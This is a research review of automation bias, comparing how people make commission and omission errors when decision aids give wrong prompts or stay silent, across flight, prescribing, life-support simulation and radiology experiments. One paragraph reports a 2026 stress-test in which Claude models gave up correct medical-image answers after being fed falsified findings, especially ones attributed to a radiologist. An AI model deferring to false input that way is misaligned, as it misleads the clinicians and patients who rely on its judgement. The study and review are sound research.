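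Following the less reliable source can also make sense. Suppose a fault is as likely as not before either source reports. A computer that is right 80% of the time then reports overheating, while gauges that are right 90% of the time show nothing wrong. If the two make mistakes independently, the chance that the core is overheating is still about 31%. Few supervisors would accept that risk to keep the power on. Real faults are far rarer, which would make the figure much lower, but Skitka didn't tell the students how rare they were. We could call the lean a bias only if we knew it was larger than the harm from each kind of mistake justified, and the scenarios didn't describe that harm precisely enough to settle the question.

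Action bias makes the earlier experiments harder to interpret. Waiting could be disastrous after the false fire message, as in the reactor scenario, so some people probably shut down as much because they feared ignoring a fire as because they trusted the machine. But action bias can't explain every commission error. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, the false alerts moved students towards giving less treatment. A preference for the mistake that seems less harmful would explain both the shutdowns and the prescribing errors better than a preference for action.

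### Does "no preference" mean that people failed to look?

Skitka argues by elimination that people cut their analysis short. Students who had both the aid's prompt and the gauges in front of them didn't discount the gauges, so people in the earlier experiments must have failed to look at them.

The study's setting was very different from the one it was supposed to explain. The students made hypothetical choices with no time limit, no joystick to hold steady and no consequences. Discounting may happen under pressure, when people have no time to work out which source deserves more weight. The format also strongly hinted that the percentages were supposed to matter, because the students answered 18 questions in a row that differed only in two percentages and a detail about the risk. Giving each student a single choice and no percentages would have been a harder test.

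In practice, people have to judge how reliable each source is, and they may discount a source because they misjudge its reliability. A pilot who wrongly thinks that fire sensors never fail will give too little weight to a normal temperature reading, but might choose well if given the true figures. This objection is weaker against Skitka's gauge experiment, because she had told the students in it that the gauges were always accurate.

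The most serious problem is that the scenarios left out the search for evidence. Each one told the students what the gauges showed, so the studies could provide evidence against discounting but could not observe anyone failing to check. The pilots' phantom memories suggest a third possibility, that people can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Skitka's. People don't automatically give a gauge less weight because a computer contradicts it. This counts against the strongest form of the authority theory, but it doesn't show what people do when they are busy and have to find the gauge reading themselves.

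Other work by Skitka's group suggests that the cause may depend on how easy the evidence is to get. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an early study found that a belief in computers' superior judgement strongly predicted whether people followed recommendations that contradicted the available information. The information in that study was easy to see. In a later study, published in 2000, this belief was fairly weakly connected to commission errors, and Skitka and her co-authors argued that attention and effort matter more when information is harder to get. If they are right, making the evidence easy to see will prevent some errors but leave others that depend on people's belief in the computer's judgement.

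### How a prompt alters a quick decision

Researchers have more recently studied this question in experiments that examine the timing of people's decisions. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, using a task from air traffic control. Participants see pairs of aircraft and decide whether each pair will come too close, sometimes with advice from an automated aid. In the model, the brain keeps a separate running total of evidence for each answer, "conflict" and "no conflict", and the first total to reach a set threshold determines the response.

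Advice can affect this race in two ways. Excitation makes evidence for the answer the aid recommends build up faster, and inhibition makes evidence for the other answer build up more slowly. If *v* is the rate at which evidence for an answer builds up without advice, the rate becomes *v* + *E* for the recommended answer and *v* − *I* for the other.

Suppose the threshold is 100 units and the right answer is "no conflict". Without the aid, evidence builds up at 50 units a second for "no conflict" and 40 for "conflict", so the person chooses correctly after 2 seconds. Now suppose the aid wrongly advises "conflict". If inhibition cuts the rate for "no conflict" to 35, the person chooses "conflict" after 2.5 seconds, because the rate for "conflict" is still 40. If excitation instead raises the rate for "conflict" to 60, the person chooses it after about 1.7 seconds. Both produce a commission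 error, but inhibition makes the person slower than they would have been alone, and excitation makes them faster. Researchers can therefore estimate *E* and *I* from people's choices and response times.

In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each made 2,400 such decisions, either alone or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Correct advice made them more accurate, while wrong advice made them less accurate and slower. In the model, inhibition produced this effect, so participants could not have responded on the advice alone, because the recommended answer still had to reach the threshold on evidence from the display.

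A follow-up, *Automated decision aids* (2023), compared an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. Participants mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser. With the more reliable one, the advice itself counted as evidence and pushed them directly towards the recommended answer. This happened more in people who said they trusted the aid more. According to Strickland and colleagues' summary of these experiments, people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is better.

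Inhibition looks much like discounting, since people consult the display but evidence against the prompt accumulates more slowly. Excitation is closer to short-circuited analysis, because people need less evidence from the display before responding. So the answer to Skitka's question may vary with the quality of the aid, and the best aids may be the most likely to cut an assessment short. These findings carry over to a cockpit only to a limited extent, because the participants made fast, repetitive choices with all the evidence on one screen. The mental processes were also inferred from timing, without observing where anyone looked, so a slower build-up of contrary evidence could also mean that people were paying less attention to it.

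### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

One prediction of the authority theory is easy to test. If people follow prompts because they defer to machines, they should follow the same wrong advice less often when they believe it comes from a person.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each participant diagnosed eight cases and received advice on each, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

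The label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, but there is no sign in the results that physicians defer to machines in particular. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians got both of the cases with inaccurate advice wrong. There was no group without advice, so we can't tell how many of them would have made the same mistakes alone.

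The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but relied on it just as much, so asking people how much they trust advice may not show how much they rely on it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that physicians anchor on a diagnosis once they have read it and start looking for features that fit it. A colleague's opinion can have this effect too. The difference in hospitals may be timing, because physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, while software can show its answer first.

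Opinions of AI advice also vary between studies. Radiologists rated it lower in *Do as AI say*, but physicians in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* rated advice more highly when it was labeled as coming from AI. They were also most accurate when that advice came with a visual annotation on the X-ray. All the advice in this experiment was correct, so it could not test for commission errors.

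The best evidence that labelling advice as an AI's can change people's decisions comes from a trust game. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found that people relied too much on AI advice, even when it contradicted the context and their own judgement. In the game, as Jovchevski and colleagues describe it, a player looked at a stranger's record in earlier rounds, judged how likely the stranger was to cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate too. Among players who thought the stranger very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% of those who were advised to cooperate and told the advice came from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it was attributed to a human expert.

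Those players had seen the contrary evidence and drawn the right conclusion from it before the advice arrived, so a failure to look can't explain why they changed their minds. This is the clearest case of discounting among the experiments described here, but the players were guessing a stranger's intentions, and nobody can be very sure of such a guess. A physician looking at an X-ray has firmer evidence to weigh against the advice.

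Roy, Rashid and Mia ran a related test in which the decision-maker was itself an AI system.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about medical images, then gave each model a false finding that contradicted its answer. The strongest model gave up a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding was attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. The attributed source may not be the reason for this difference, because the radiologist's statement arrived as ordinary text in the conversation, while the tool's finding arrived as data, and only if the model chose to call the tool.

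In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, Irlenbusch concludes that the evidence doesn't show a general tendency either to shun algorithms or to favour them. People underuse good systems and over-rely on poor ones. They may treat a machine label mainly as a clue to how reliable the advice is, in which case the label's effect would depend on the task and on how well they think they could do it themselves.

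## Do people who follow a wrong prompt skip the evidence or fail to take it in?

Skitka's scenarios gave students the gauge readings, and the air traffic researchers inferred from response times how people had weighed the evidence. Neither set of studies recorded what people looked at before deciding. A group in Berlin did so by hiding each reading until the participant clicked on it. About half of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis in the Berlin experiments had opened all the evidence they needed to reject it. When the researchers questioned five such people, four could not correctly say what the evidence had shown.

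### A control room with hidden readings

The Berlin group used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until something breaks. Nine faults can occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, such as a blocked valve, a leaking valve or a defective sensor. When a fault occurs, an alarm lights up and a clock starts. The operator has to work out what is wrong, order the matching repair from a menu, and control the affected part by hand during the minute the repair takes. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays on.

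An automated aid can supply the diagnosis. To check it, the operator clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, and the reading appears for ten seconds. Each fault has its own pattern of symptoms, so the experimenters could list in advance the readings that would confirm or refute each diagnosis. Checking a diagnosis takes two readings for the simplest faults and three or four for the harder ones. For the hardest, the readings leave two possible diagnoses, and the operator has to tell them apart by adjusting the system and watching how it responds.

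The computer logged every click, so researchers could see whether a person opened everything they needed before accepting a diagnosis, and how long they took. But they couldn't tell from the log whether the person actually looked at a reading once it was on the screen. Operators also had to record the carbon dioxide level once a minute and click on an icon that appeared at random about twice a minute, so checking a diagnosis left less time for these tasks.

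### The first wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students on this simulation one day and tested them on another. Fourteen worked without an aid, and three other groups of 14 each used a different version of it. The first version only named the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

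The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and got the next one wrong. Six of the 14 students (42.9%) followed the wrong diagnosis with the first version, seven (50%) with the second and five (35.7%) with the third. Without an aid, one of 14 students (about 7%) failed to diagnose the same fault correctly.

Few of these students had been obviously careless. While the aid was working properly, they opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed. As the session went on, they opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful but kept opening the ones they needed, which is a sensible way to save effort.

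Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 7 had left out part of the check and 11 had opened every reading needed to show that the aid was wrong. As a group, the 18 had opened about as many of the necessary readings as the students who caught the mistake. But the students who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it went through the contradictory readings at their usual pace.

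Manzey and colleagues took this unchanged pace as a sign that the students hadn't noticed the conflict. Misunderstanding seemed unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. The researchers called the effect "looking-but-not-seeing" and compared it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They also cited an eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in which pilots looked at the display showing the automation's mode and still made mistakes about the mode.

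Timing alone can't show whether people skipped the evidence or discounted it, though. Someone who is sure that the aid is right may discount an odd reading instantly. The extra time could also result from noticing the conflict, in which case it wouldn't explain why some students noticed and others didn't. Manzey and colleagues accepted that the first experiment was inconclusive and ran a second.

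### Asking people what they had just seen

In the second experiment, 88 engineering students all used the third version of the aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, which was wrong. The student then reported which fault the aid had named, which readings they had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to each other. The researchers compared these answers with the log.

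Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had left out part of the check. The other five had opened everything they needed, but four could not report it correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. The fourth couldn't recall how two readings he had opened related to each other. Only the fifth knew the readings contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it.

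Ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation for these answers, since the questions came straight after the decision and only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall what they had checked. The three students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow resemble the pilots who remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. Nobody could tell whether the pilots had looked at the instruments, but according to the log, the three students had the true reading on the screen. This makes Mosier's explanation, that people see what they expect, more plausible for the pilots too.

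Some doubt remains, because students who noticed a contradiction had a good reason to remember the reading. We should expect them to recall it better, whatever caused the errors. A student with a hazy memory could also have worked out from the aid's diagnosis what the nitrogen flow should have been. A stricter test would stop the simulation just after the student opens the contradictory reading, before any decision, and ask for its value.

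The experiment also tested whether people make fewer errors once they have seen the aid fail. Half the students got a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session as well as at the end. Two of these 44 students (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had not seen the aid fail before. If the earlier failure made no difference, the 11 errors would be split at least this unevenly by chance about one time in 20.

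The totals make the benefit look more even than it was. Some students saw five correct diagnoses before the final one and others saw 20, and splitting them on this basis gives four groups of 22.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final one | Errors among students who had never seen a failure | Errors among students who had seen one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

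Almost all of the difference comes from the short sessions, but the lesson does not seem to wear off in the long ones. In the logs of the long sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this gap did not close over time. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and then rose slowly as the aid got more diagnoses right, so a person's stated trust can recover without a change in their habit of checking.

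### What the logs of drug alerts add

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analyzes logs from the prescribing experiment with 120 medical students, in which false alerts led to many commission errors. The logs recorded whether students opened the entry for the flagged medicine in the built-in drug reference. Students opened it in 111 of the 227 scenarios with a false alert, or just under half. They had no time limit and no competing task, so neither time pressure nor multitasking can explain why they left the rest unchecked.

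Students obeyed the false alert 82.8% of the time when they did not open the entry, and still obeyed it 45.9% of the time when they did. Among students who used the reference in these scenarios, those who made commission errors spent about 24% of their time in it, compared with about 30% for those who did not.

The gap between 82.8% and 45.9% probably overstates the effect of opening the reference. Students chose whether to check, and those who did may have been more conscientious or may already have suspected that the alert was wrong. Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that less checking caused more errors, and it would be strange if it had no effect. But to measure the effect, an experiment would have to randomly assign who sees the entry.

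Lyell and colleagues compare the errors students made after opening the drug reference entry to the "looking without seeing" in the AutoCAMS experiments. The comparison is fairly loose, because a flow meter gives one number while a drug reference gives a long text. The log looks the same whether a student looked at the entry without taking it in, read part of it attentively but missed the relevant line, or read that the medicine was safe and withheld it anyway because withholding seemed the less harmful mistake.

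Another result counts against inattention as the main cause here. In a separate analysis of the same experiment, students who missed dangerous prescriptions had put less mental effort into the task than those who caught them. Lyell and colleagues found no such difference for commission errors, which they call curious. If inattention had led students to obey false alerts, we would expect them to have put in less effort too.

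The aid also affected what students checked. Each of these scenarios contained a dangerous medicine that the system had failed to flag, and students opened its entry only 15.4% of the time, compared with 47.1% when they had no aid. They checked the safe medicine named in the false alert about as often as they checked the dangerous one without an aid. A prompt can therefore lead people to check what it names and to check other things less.

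### How much of the short-circuited account survives?

Skitka inferred that people who follow a wrong prompt have not looked at the other evidence. The logs support this for some of those people.

| Experiment | Commission errors | Left out some of the evidence needed | Opened all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCAMS, first experiment | 18 | 7 (39%) | 11 (61%) |
| AutoCAMS, second experiment | 11 | 6 (55%) | 5 (45%) |
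| Drug alerts | 147 | 96 (65%) | 51 (35%) |

The difference between the two settings may come from the training. The Berlin students had spent hours learning to diagnose faults, and checking had become part of their routine. The medical students learned how to use the drug reference from a video. A drilled routine would plausibly make people less likely to skip the check but more likely to do it without taking in the evidence.

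"Left out some of the evidence" is also a broader category than "failed to look". In AutoCAMS it includes anyone who skipped even one of three or four readings. An incomplete check doesn't usually lead to an error. Manzey and colleagues report that almost all the students in the second experiment who had never seen the aid fail skipped some checks, but only a minority of them followed the wrong diagnosis.

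Skitka's account therefore needs amending. People can cut their analysis short by not opening the evidence, as she thought, or by opening it but no longer thinking about what it means. Either way, they act without using the contrary evidence, though a supervisor would see only the second group open it. A rule that everyone must open the readings before accepting a diagnosis would deal with the first kind of error but do little about the second, because those people already open them.

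Looking at the evidence without taking it in is also hard to place in the moral distinction that Jovchevski and colleagues draw between people who never consult the evidence and people who overrule it. A student who opened the nitrogen reading and remembered it as normal had consulted the evidence but had not overruled it.

These experiments offer one clear case of discounting, but that does not show that discounting is rare. Only five students in the second experiment followed the wrong diagnosis after checking it fully, and with one case in five, the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about 70%. The other figures are nearly as imprecise. Across the two AutoCAMS experiments, 13 of the 29 students who erred had checked incompletely, so the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about a quarter and two-thirds. The overall error rate also varied. With the same version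 of the aid and no earlier failure, it was 36% in the first experiment and 20% in the second, and earlier studies by the same group had found rates from 21% to 75%.

### Does a harder check lead to more errors?

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in their review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, pointed out that people rely too much on aids even when they have only one task. Researchers had long assumed that this happens mainly when people have several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera suggested that the difficulty of checking the aid might be a cause.

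In the AutoCAMS logs, students checked less when checking was harder. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for intermediate ones and 91.1% for the hardest. For the hardest faults, students with the most automated version of the aid checked least. Most of them opened the readings but tended to skip the adjustments needed to tell two diagnoses apart.

It is unclear whether this leads to more commission errors. Manzey and colleagues couldn't test it in their first experiment, because every student met the same wrong diagnosis. In the prescribing experiment, some scenarios had eight medicines to prescribe and others had three. Students spent a much smaller share of their time in the drug reference when there were eight (19.5%, compared with 33.6%), but they opened the entry for the falsely flagged medicine about as often. Lyell and colleagues found that neither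 the longer lists nor interruptions increased errors. This is a weak test, because a longer list makes the whole job harder, but checking any one alert still means opening and reading one entry. A better experiment would keep the job the same and make the contrary evidence slower to reach.

### Does time pressure lead to more errors?

Pilots in Mosier's 2007 study searched less thoroughly when they were short of time, which might suggest that deadlines cause commission errors. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured the search directly. Their 45 participants looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey, and participants used the mouse to move a window that revealed about 6% of it at a time. Some had ten seconds per image and others had five.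 In half the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether there was a threat.

With only five seconds, participants detected threats less well, and they uncovered less of the image when it contained no threat. A person can confirm a true alarm as soon as they find the knife, but has to search the whole image to rule out a false one. Time pressure therefore probably reduces the evidence people gather against a false prompt more than the evidence they gather for a true one. The false engine fire was similarly hard to catch because the pilots had to notice that five signs were missing.

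Other studies show that people follow an aid more when they are short of time, though this often helps them. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises work by Rice and Keller (2009) with a highly reliable aid. People with enough time tended to ignore its advice and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure they followed it more and did as well as the aid or better.

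In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. They changed their minds in 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. The system's advice also improved their accuracy more after two seconds than after ten.

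When the system was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy at every viewing time. The drop was larger after two seconds of viewing (44%) than after ten (31%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Each participant saw only two pieces of wrong advice at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It also tells us little about whether people skip checking, because the photographs were gone by the time the advice appeared.

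Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a similar pattern among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate, with a time limit on half the images. Under time pressure, they moved further towards the AI's figure. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements no more often under time pressure, but when it did, the final estimate was further from the truth.

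Rosbach and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed, and cite Rieger and Manzey (2022) for a case in which people relied on an aid less when time was short. The results probably differ partly because experimenters shortened different things. Limiting how long people can look at a photograph weakens their own judgement, which makes it reasonable to rely on an accurate aid. Cutting the time between a prompt and the decision takes away the chance to check the prompt. An engine fire is closer to the second situation, so experiments that limit only the viewing time provide little evidence about it.

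### Does a more automated aid lead to more errors?

Studies disagree on whether an aid that recommends an action is more dangerous than one that only identifies the problem. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment suggested that it is. So did an experiment on command and control decisions by Rovira and colleagues (2007), which Manzey and colleagues describe. There, wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended one specific course of action as the best. McGuirl and Sarter's later icing study found no extra harm from commands.

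The first AutoCAMS experiment found none either. The most automated version had the fewest errors, but with 14 students in each group, a gap of one or two people is too small to be meaningful. The level of automation did affect how people checked. Students with the most automated version took 20.9 seconds on average to order the correct repair, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two, although all three versions gave the same diagnoses. They also spent less time verifying than students whose aid only named the fault.

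Lorenz and colleagues (2002) had found nearly the opposite with essentially the same task. Their most automated aid carried out the repair unless the operator vetoed it, and people who used it spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses. Practice effects make this result harder to interpret, as Manzey and colleagues point out, but a difference in design may explain the disagreement. The aid with the veto waited for a fixed interval before acting, so operators saved no time by accepting the diagnosis quickly and could use the wait to check it. In the later experiment, the repair started as soon as the student confirmed. If this explanation is right, checking depends less on how much an aid does than on whether the user can save time by agreeing with it. A direct test would give two groups the same automated repair, with a fixed delay for only one of them.

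### Checking advice from newer AI systems

Recent studies have started to record how people use the evidence behind AI advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants checked facts with the help of an AI's verdict, its explanations and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more followed its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the evidence less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

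The second correlation is modest, since trust accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how much people used the evidence. Causation may also run in both directions, because people who check more will find more of an AI's mistakes and may trust it less. Another participant described losing trust in the AI after seeing its decision contradict the evidence.

*Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based hiring software, logged how long people spent on pages at different levels of detail and how often they clicked. One group was told in its instructions that the system made errors. This group clicked on the detail pages an average of about 22 times, compared with 12 for a group without the warning, and spent more time on them (74 seconds, compared with 48). But it spent far less time on the main pages at the same level, so total time would have made it look less careful. People varied so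 much that, with only about 30 in each group, the difference in clicks could be due to chance.

People who look only briefly at the evidence aren't always careless. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a study in which researchers hid an attention test inside the explanations accompanying an AI's suggestions. Some participants looked at the explanations for only a few seconds and missed the test. Yet they had worked on the task as seriously as the others, and the researchers concluded that the test was too well hidden. Across all participants, accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards. Many people apparently got what they needed from a glance, and viewing time can't distinguish them from people who glanced and took in nothing.

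## Are commission errors more common than omission errors, and do they share causes?

Two research groups have measured both errors in the same people, but they got opposite results on which has the higher raw rate. Skitka's students made more commission errors in a simulated flight task, while medical students prescribing drugs made more omission errors. Much of the difference comes from how often people make the same mistakes without an aid.

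### The flight task with and without an aid

Skitka gave the aid to half of her 80 students, and the other half watched the gauges and the map without it. Each student flew eight trials of just over eight minutes each. A gauge that entered its red zone returned to a safe reading after ten seconds, so a student who looked away for too long lost the chance to respond.

Students with the aid made omission errors on an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%). Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events (3%). Students with the aid made commission errors on an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives (65%). Only one of them made no commission errors, and 23% followed all six directives.

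In her discussion, Skitka gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but the mean she reports implies 59%. The lower figure is the one to use because it matches the 41% error rate that Aviation Today gives for the published study. The 65% may be a mistake, since it is also the commission error rate.

Commission errors were also more common in Skitka's next experiment. Working alone or in pairs, 144 students made an average of 3.25 commission errors and 1.85 omission errors, again out of six chances for each. The airline pilots all obeyed the false fire message, but they missed only about 55% of the faults that the automation failed to announce.

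Students with the aid still did better overall. In Skitka's 1998 report, they responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) summarises the study by saying that the unaided participants out-performed the aided ones, but this is true of the events on which the aid failed, not of the task as a whole.

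We can calculate from the averages that students with the aid gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly, about 2.3 fewer on the events it missed, and about 3.9 fewer on the events where its directive was wrong. One wrong directive therefore cancelled the benefit of about five correct ones, and one missed event the benefit of about three.

Skitka reported no unaided rate for commission errors, but the unaided students' total of 83.68 correct responses adds up only if all six events with wrong directives are counted as correct. The students may have responded correctly to all six, which would put the baseline rate close to zero. But Skitka may have credited them with those events automatically, in which case the baseline is unknown.

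### The prescribing experiment

In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, each scenario with a faulty alert system gave students one chance to make each error. The system failed to flag a dangerous medicine and falsely flagged a safe one. Students prescribed the dangerous medicine (an omission error) in 77.8% of these scenarios and left out the safe one (a commission error) in 64.3%, so omission errors were more common by 13.5 percentage points.

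The scenarios came in three versions: a short list of medicines, a short list with an interruption, and a long list. Omission errors were more common than commission errors in all three, but the evidence for this difference is fairly weak because it was statistically significant only in the version with an interruption (79.3% for omission against 59.5% for commission).

The baseline matters more. With no alerts at all, students prescribed the dangerous medicine 49.1% of the time, so a large part of the 77.8% had nothing to do with the aid. They left out the equivalent safe medicine only 7.4% of the time. Subtracting these rates gives the errors that the faulty system added:

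- omission errors: 77.8 − 49.1 = 28.7 percentage points
- commission errors: 64.3 − 7.4 = 56.9 percentage points

By this count, false alerts increased errors about twice as much as missing alerts did. Commission errors rose by 65.8, 53.5 and 51.7 points in the three versions, and omission errors by 33.3, 24.5 and 26.7. The order of the two error types is also more consistent across versions after the correction than in the raw figures.

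Subtraction is also biased, though. Nearly half of the students missed the danger even without the faulty system, so a missing alert could add at most 50.9 percentage points to the error rate, whereas a false alert could add up to 92.6. We can correct for this by calculating the share of correct answers lost because of the faulty system. This was 56% for omission errors (28.7 of a possible 50.9 points) and 61% for commission errors (56.9 of 92.6), assuming that the faulty system did not also turn some wrong answers into right ones. By this measure, the two kinds of failure were almost equally harmful.

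Depending on the measure, the same experiment can show that omission errors are more common, that commission errors are twice as large a problem, or that the two differ little. A hospital that wants to know how often a faulty alert system will leave a patient with the wrong prescription needs the raw error rates. To find out how many of those errors are due to the system, it should subtract the baseline rate. The share of correct answers lost is the best measure of the psychological effect, because it describes how strongly each type of failure swayed people who would otherwise have answered correctly.

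### False alarms and false all-clears in radiology

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions. Each time, they decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that the researchers had made up but presented as coming from AI programs. Twelve results were wrong, with eight healthy patients labelled "Abnormal" and four patients with lung cancer labelled "Normal". The analysis covers five radiologists, because a sixth saw through the cover story.

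In one AI session, the radiologists believed the results would stay in the patient's file, and the AI did not outline suspicious areas. They ordered unnecessary scans for 86.0% of the healthy patients the AI had flagged and failed to order scans for 33.0% of the cancers it had marked as normal, a gap of 53 percentage points. Without AI, the same radiologists had already ordered scans for 51.4% of those healthy patients and missed only 2.7% of those cancers. The wrong AI results therefore added 34.6 points to unnecessary scans and 30.3 points to missed cancers, a gap of about 4 points. In the other two AI sessions, subtracting the error rates without AI shrinks the gap from 54 points to about 5 and from 60 to about 11.

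However, the gap is large again when measured as a share of correct answers lost, at 71% for unnecessary scans and 31% for missed cancers. All of these numbers are weak evidence, because five radiologists and four cancers give only 20 readings per session, and the plausible range for the unaided rate of unnecessary scans is 19% to 82%.

The missed cancers also count as commission errors, because the software marked these patients' images "Normal" and the experimenter read the word aloud. Bernstein and colleagues' experiment therefore compares false alarms with false all-clears, and provides little evidence about errors made when the software gives no result.

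The radiologists seem to have resisted the false all-clears more than the false alarms, which is reasonable if missing a cancer is worse than ordering a needless scan. This fits the prediction in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) that people would be more reluctant to follow wrong AI advice when it could lead to a missed case than when it could lead to a false alarm.

*MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI omission trust" for treating either the absence of an alert or a low-risk result as positive evidence that the patient is safe. It calls the problem almost entirely overlooked. That may be true of recent work on clinical AI, but researchers have studied how people respond to the absence of an alert since the 1990s. Combining the two cases also hides a possible difference between them. A doctor who reads "low risk" can weigh that result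 against the patient's symptoms, whereas the absence of an alert may never prompt the doctor to consider the risk.

An earlier mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues (2004) did test what happens when software fails to mark a cancer. According to Bernstein and colleagues, readers without software correctly identified 46% of a set of cancers, while a separate group whose software had failed to mark those cancers identified 21%. The miss rate was therefore 54% without software and 79% with it. The share of correct answers was lower by a little over half, a drop similar to that among the medical students whose system failed to flag a dangerous drug.

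| Experiment | How the aid failed | Errors with no aid | Errors when the aid failed | Points added | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight task | Silence | 3% | 41% | 38 | 39% |
| Flight task | Wrong directive | About 0, or unknown | 65% | Up to 65 | Up to 65% |
| Prescribing | Silence | 49.1% | 77.8% | 28.7 | 56% |
| Prescribing | False alert | 7.4% | 64.3% | 56.9 | 61% |
| Mammography | Silence | 54% | 79% | 25 | 54% |
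| Chest X-rays, results kept in file | False all-clear | 2.7% | 33.0% | 30.3 | 31% |
| Chest X-rays, results kept in file | False alarm | 51.4% | 86.0% | 34.6 | 71% |

In the two experiments that tested both silence and wrong prompts, wrong prompts did more harm than silence after the correction, although the difference in prescribing was small on the last measure. This is reasonable evidence that a wrong prompt is at least as harmful as silence each time it occurs, but it doesn't show which error happens more often at work.

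### Why the rates are hard to compare

Experimenters usually give people equal numbers of chances to make each error, but workplaces don't. For example, a system might check 1,000 prescriptions, of which 20 are dangerous. If it missed two of the dangerous ones and falsely flagged 49 of the 980 safe ones, doctors would have two chances to make an omission error and 49 to make a commission error. If they behaved like the medical students, they would make about two omission errors and 32 commission errors.

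Working doctors would probably follow fewer of the false alerts, since clinicians frequently override medication alerts. But even if they ignored nine in ten, about five commission errors would remain. Error counts also don't measure how much harm each error does. In the prescribing experiment, a pharmacist rated one of the nine dangerous prescriptions as potentially lethal and five as serious. Leaving out a safe medicine may do much less harm, depending on what it was for.

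Commission errors are also easier to avoid than omission errors. To avoid an omission error in the flight task, a student had to keep scanning the gauges while steering, with no warning of an event and ten seconds to catch it. With a wrong directive, the student knew when to look and which gauge to check. Based on difficulty alone, we would expect fewer commission errors, so their higher rate suggests that the directives strongly influenced the students.

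In the prescribing experiment, students could avoid a commission error by opening a drug reference from the alert. To avoid an omission error, they had to suspect a medicine that nothing on the screen flagged, and know or look up why it was dangerous for that patient. Almost half failed to do this without an aid, which suggests that many omissions came from gaps in knowledge.

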